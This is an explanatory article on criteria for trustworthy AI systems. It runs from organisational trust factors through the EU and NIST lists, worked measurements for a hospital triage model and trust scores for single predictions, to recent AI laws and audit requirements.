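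The hospital can estimate s more accurately by testing the black box on its own scans before using it on patients. If the black box does well, the main reason to prefer the readable model becomes much weaker. If neither model is good enough, the hospital can leave the scans to its doctors, or use the black box only for the kinds of scan it handled well in the test.

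## What criteria have been proposed for a trustworthy system?

Accuracy is only one criterion for a trustworthy system. A hospital might also want a model to treat groups of patients fairly, protect their records, and let nurses overrule it. Researchers and governments have written lists of such criteria, and legislators have turned some of the criteria into law. The lists serve different purposes, and few of their items have a test that everyone accepts.

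### Ability, benevolence and integrity

In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) proposed an influential list of criteria for judging whether a person, rather than a machine, is trustworthy: ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability means skill in a particular domain, so a patient may trust a surgeon to operate but not to do his taxes. Benevolence is how far the patient believes the surgeon wants to do good to him. Integrity means that the surgeon keeps to principles the patient finds acceptable.

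The person who trusts judges the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity, so these three factors help to explain trust but don't show whether it is deserved. Mayer and Davis (1999), in *The Effect of the Performance Appraisal System on Trust for Management*, tested the factors in a 14-month field study of employees. Trust in top management rose after the introduction of an appraisal system that employees found more acceptable, and the three factors accounted for the link between employees' views of the system and their trust. This result supports the factors as an explanation of why people trust their managers, but doesn't show that the managers had become more trustworthy.

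Dietz and Den Hartog later added predictability. They also described "deterrence-based" trust, in which someone feels safe only because something, such as regulation, limits what the other party can do. They regard this as a form of distrust, which fits Ryan's view of the sexist employer who behaves well out of fear of the law.

### From people to technologies

In *The relationship between trust in AI and trustworthy machine learning technologies* (2019), Toreini, Aitken and colleagues tried to apply this list to machine learning. Ability translates fairly easily into accuracy and speed. Benevolence and integrity are harder to apply, and they think people can judge these qualities in a black box only by judging the company that develops or uses it.

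They propose four classes of technology that could support trust:

- fairness technologies, which detect or prevent discrimination
- explainability technologies, which explain outcomes to the people concerned
- auditability technologies, which let outsiders monitor or challenge a model
- safety technologies, which keep a model working as intended when someone attacks it

The list is for developers, and it omits accuracy because Toreini and colleagues treat it as a precondition. They linked the four classes to the original three factors through an intermediate set of human, environmental and technological qualities, and used their own judgment to rate how much each class matters to each quality, so the derivation is not strict. They also compared the classes with more than 30 policy documents and found all of them related.

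Safety has an unusually narrow meaning here. If a model that nobody has tampered with sends home a patient who is having a heart attack, the error counts as a failure of accuracy, not safety. *Technologies for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a follow-up survey by Toreini and Aitken (2020), renames the class "safety & security".

The 2019 paper also cites Lipton as concluding that explainability increases trust, but Lipton said only that it may make people feel more at ease with a model.

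### Two official lists

In April 2019, the European Commission's expert group published guidelines with seven requirements, which Altiorem's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* lists. A system should let people oversee it and make their own decisions, be robust and safe, protect privacy and manage data well, be transparent, treat people fairly, and serve the wellbeing of society and the environment. Someone should also be accountable for it. According to ERA Portal Austria's *AI Ethics Guidelines*, systems should meet all seven to be deemed trustworthy, and a list of questions helps to check each one. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019) notes that the questions are mainly for developers and the organisations that use their systems. Those who build or use a system therefore do much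 of the checking themselves.

The American list comes from the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. It was published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, and more than 240 organisations contributed to it over 18 months. The 2023 version is still current, but a notice on it says that a revision is in progress, and that in July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

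In NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the chapter that contains the list, a trustworthy system is

- valid and reliable
- safe
- secure and resilient
- accountable and transparent
- explainable and interpretable
- privacy-enhanced
- fair, with harmful bias managed.

NIST considers validity and reliability necessary for trustworthiness. It also warns that a system is only as trustworthy as its weakest characteristic. Suppose a hospital committee gives a model nine out of ten for six characteristics and two out of ten for validity. The average is eight, but by NIST's reasoning the committee should reject the model.

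### Which criteria have an accepted test?

NIST takes its definitions of validity, reliability, accuracy, robustness and safety from international standards, but it has no such definition for explainability or fairness. The criteria with standard definitions are roughly the ones that are easier to test. Developers can measure accuracy on a test set, but to measure fairness they first have to choose among at least 21 mathematical definitions, by Toreini and colleagues' count. Explainability has several tests, which can give conflicting results, and environmental and societal wellbeing is too broad for any single test.

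Agreeing on a test doesn't settle what score a system needs to pass. NIST's framework leaves the choice of measures and thresholds to human judgement, so an organisation that adopts it still has to set its own requirements for a trustworthy system.

The table applies the criteria to a model that ranks patients by urgency when they arrive at an emergency department. The measurements are examples, and a hospital could reasonably choose others.

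| Criterion | Possible measurement | What the measurement misses |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of patients needing intensive care within a day whom the model marked urgent | Patients who avoided intensive care only because staff treated them quickly |
| Safety | Number of patients marked non-urgent who collapsed while waiting | Dangerous errors that nurses caught in time |
| Security | Change in the ranking when testers falsify a reading | Attacks the testers didn't think of |
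| Fairness | Share of urgent patients missed in each ethnic group | Groups the hospital doesn't record, and people who can't reach the hospital |
| Privacy | Whether an attacker can tell that a patient's record was in the training data | Uses of the records that patients never agreed to |
| Explainability | How well nurses predict the new ranking when a patient's readings change | Whether the ranking is right |
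| Human oversight | Share of deliberately planted errors that nurses correct | What nurses do on a crowded night when nobody is testing them |
| Auditability | Whether an outsider can reconstruct a past decision from the records | Whether anyone corrects the fault |
| Benevolence | Whether the hospital trained the model to predict patients' needs or its own costs | Harm that nobody intended |

The last row is about the hospital because the model has no intentions to examine. None of the lists includes Lipton's suggestion to check whether a model makes mistakes on the same cases as people, although NIST recommends that accuracy measures consider how people and the system perform together.

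A model could fully meet an explainability criterion and still rank patients badly. None of the proposed lists exempts a system with good explanations from the other criteria. Mayer and colleagues' three factors do not include explainability, Toreini and colleagues make it one class of four, and NIST makes it one characteristic of seven. The European group includes it under transparency rather than as a separate requirement.

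In NIST's account, transparency helps people check whether a system meets other criteria for trustworthiness. NIST says that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate, private, secure or fair, but that it is difficult to tell whether an opaque one is. It also claims that transparency increases confidence by helping people understand a system. This second claim is about users' trust, and the experiments with flat prices and fact-checking suggest that it does not always hold.

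### When criteria conflict

Some criteria are hard to satisfy together. A system can explain a triage decision by showing the nurse similar past patients, but this could reveal those patients' medical records. NIST recognises that interpretability and privacy can conflict in this way. To check for discrimination, the hospital may have to record patients' ethnicity, which gives it more sensitive data to protect.

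Protecting privacy can also make unfairness harder to see. Suppose the model missed 100 of 1,000 urgent patients who speak the local language (10 per cent) and 4 of 20 who do not (20 per cent). To prevent anyone from identifying individuals, the hospital adds a random number between −3 and 3 to each count of missed patients before publishing it. The large group's published rate will be between 9.7 and 10.3 per cent, but the small group's could be anywhere from 5 to 35 per cent, which makes it almost useless. NIST warns that privacy techniques can reduce accuracy when data are sparse, which can affect decisions about fairness.

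Measuring such a conflict does not resolve it. The hospital could publish exact figures, pool several years of data, or let an auditor see the originals in confidence. NIST says that the choice depends on the values at stake, and that organisations should make it openly and be able to justify it.

### A score for a single prediction

The criteria in these lists apply to a system as a whole, but a nurse wants to know whether to trust its prediction for a particular patient. Many models output a confidence score, but a higher score does not always mean the prediction is more likely to be right. *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2018) therefore proposes a trust score, which compares the new case with past cases whose answers are known.

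Suppose the model sorts patients into urgent and non-urgent. For each class, the method can first discard a fraction α of past patients, those with the fewest similar patients in their class, since they may be oddities. It then measures how far the new patient's readings are from the nearest remaining patient in each class. For a model h and a new case x, the trust score is

ξ(h, x) = d(x, H_other) / d(x, H_predicted).

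Here d is distance, H_predicted is the set of remaining past cases in the class the model chose, and H_other is the set of those in the nearest other class. Suppose the model marks a patient as non-urgent. If she is 2 units from the nearest non-urgent patient and 5 from the nearest urgent one, the score is 2.5. If the distances are swapped, the score is 0.4, and the nurse should look again.

Jiang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions and with enough data, a sufficiently high score means that the model agrees with the Bayes-optimal classifier, and a sufficiently low one means that it disagrees. The Bayes-optimal classifier always chooses the most probable answer given the inputs, so no classifier that sees the same inputs can be more accurate on average. But the most probable answer can still be wrong. If 40 of every 100 patients with certain readings are urgent, the best guess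 for each is "non-urgent", which is wrong for 40 of them. Jiang and colleagues therefore claim that the score can identify unreasonable decisions, not that it can predict every mistake.

The score also depends on past cases being a good guide to new ones. It would probably not have exposed the asthma rule. The past patients most similar to a new asthmatic had mostly survived, thanks to intensive care, so a prediction of low risk would have looked well supported.

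On five standard datasets with fairly few inputs, the trust score distinguished right from wrong predictions better than the models' own confidence did. Its advantage shrank as a network that read handwritten digits became more accurate. On larger sets of images it brought little or no improvement, and Jiang and colleagues describe the result on one set with 100 classes as essentially negative.

Later researchers have built on the idea. *Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (2022) combines information about neighbouring cases with the model's own output. On credit-card default data, the method generally lowered the scores of misclassified cases. *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (2025) uses the trust score in conformal prediction, in which a model gives a set of possible answers that includes the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90 per cent.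 That rate may hold on average but not for difficult cases, and the score helps make it more even across cases.

### Criteria for explanations

For criteria specific to explanations, NIST's framework refers readers to another NIST document, *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. Under these principles, a system should give reasons for its outputs. The intended readers should be able to understand those reasons, which should correctly reflect how the system reached the output. The system should also operate only under the conditions it was designed for and when it has enough confidence in its output.

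Researchers can test whether readers understand an explanation by asking them to predict the model's outputs. They can partly test whether the explanation is faithful by randomising the model's parameters. A trust score might help with the last principle by flagging patients unlike those the model has learned to place in the predicted class.

An explanation may satisfy one principle at the expense of another. If a triage model uses 40 readings, a nurse can quickly understand an explanation that mentions only three, but that explanation leaves out the other 37. Toreini and colleagues list this trade-off between fidelity to the model and ease of understanding as an unsolved problem.

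### What the law requires

The European guidelines and the NIST framework are not legally binding, but the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, makes some similar criteria compulsory for systems it classes as high-risk, including those used for credit scoring and emergency triage. Providers must make such a system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output, and supply instructions that state its accuracy and known risks. They must also design it so that people can oversee it, including by understanding its limits, staying alert to relying on it too much, and overriding or stopping it.

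These duties do not apply yet. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists individually, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). Even then, a hospital could give nurses the power to overrule a model, and the nurses might still be unable to tell when they should.

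The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US federal bank regulator, has a framework to guide examiners who assess how banks use what it calls "super intelligence", including in credit decisions (OCC, 2026). Its 16 components include testing, performance monitoring, privacy, human control and independent challenge. There are also components for documentation and transparency, but none named after explainability.

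Illinois requires independent audits, but only of the largest developers. Its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as going beyond similar ones in California and New York because it requires an audit every year. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the requirement covers developers that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year and build frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose systems. The state can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028.

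These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model escaping its developer's control or helping someone build a weapon capable of mass casualties. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the auditors check whether a company complies with its own standards. A developer with lax standards could therefore pass, while one that narrowly missed its own stricter standards could fail. Readers would have to compare the standards as well as the audit results to learn which developer's models were safer.
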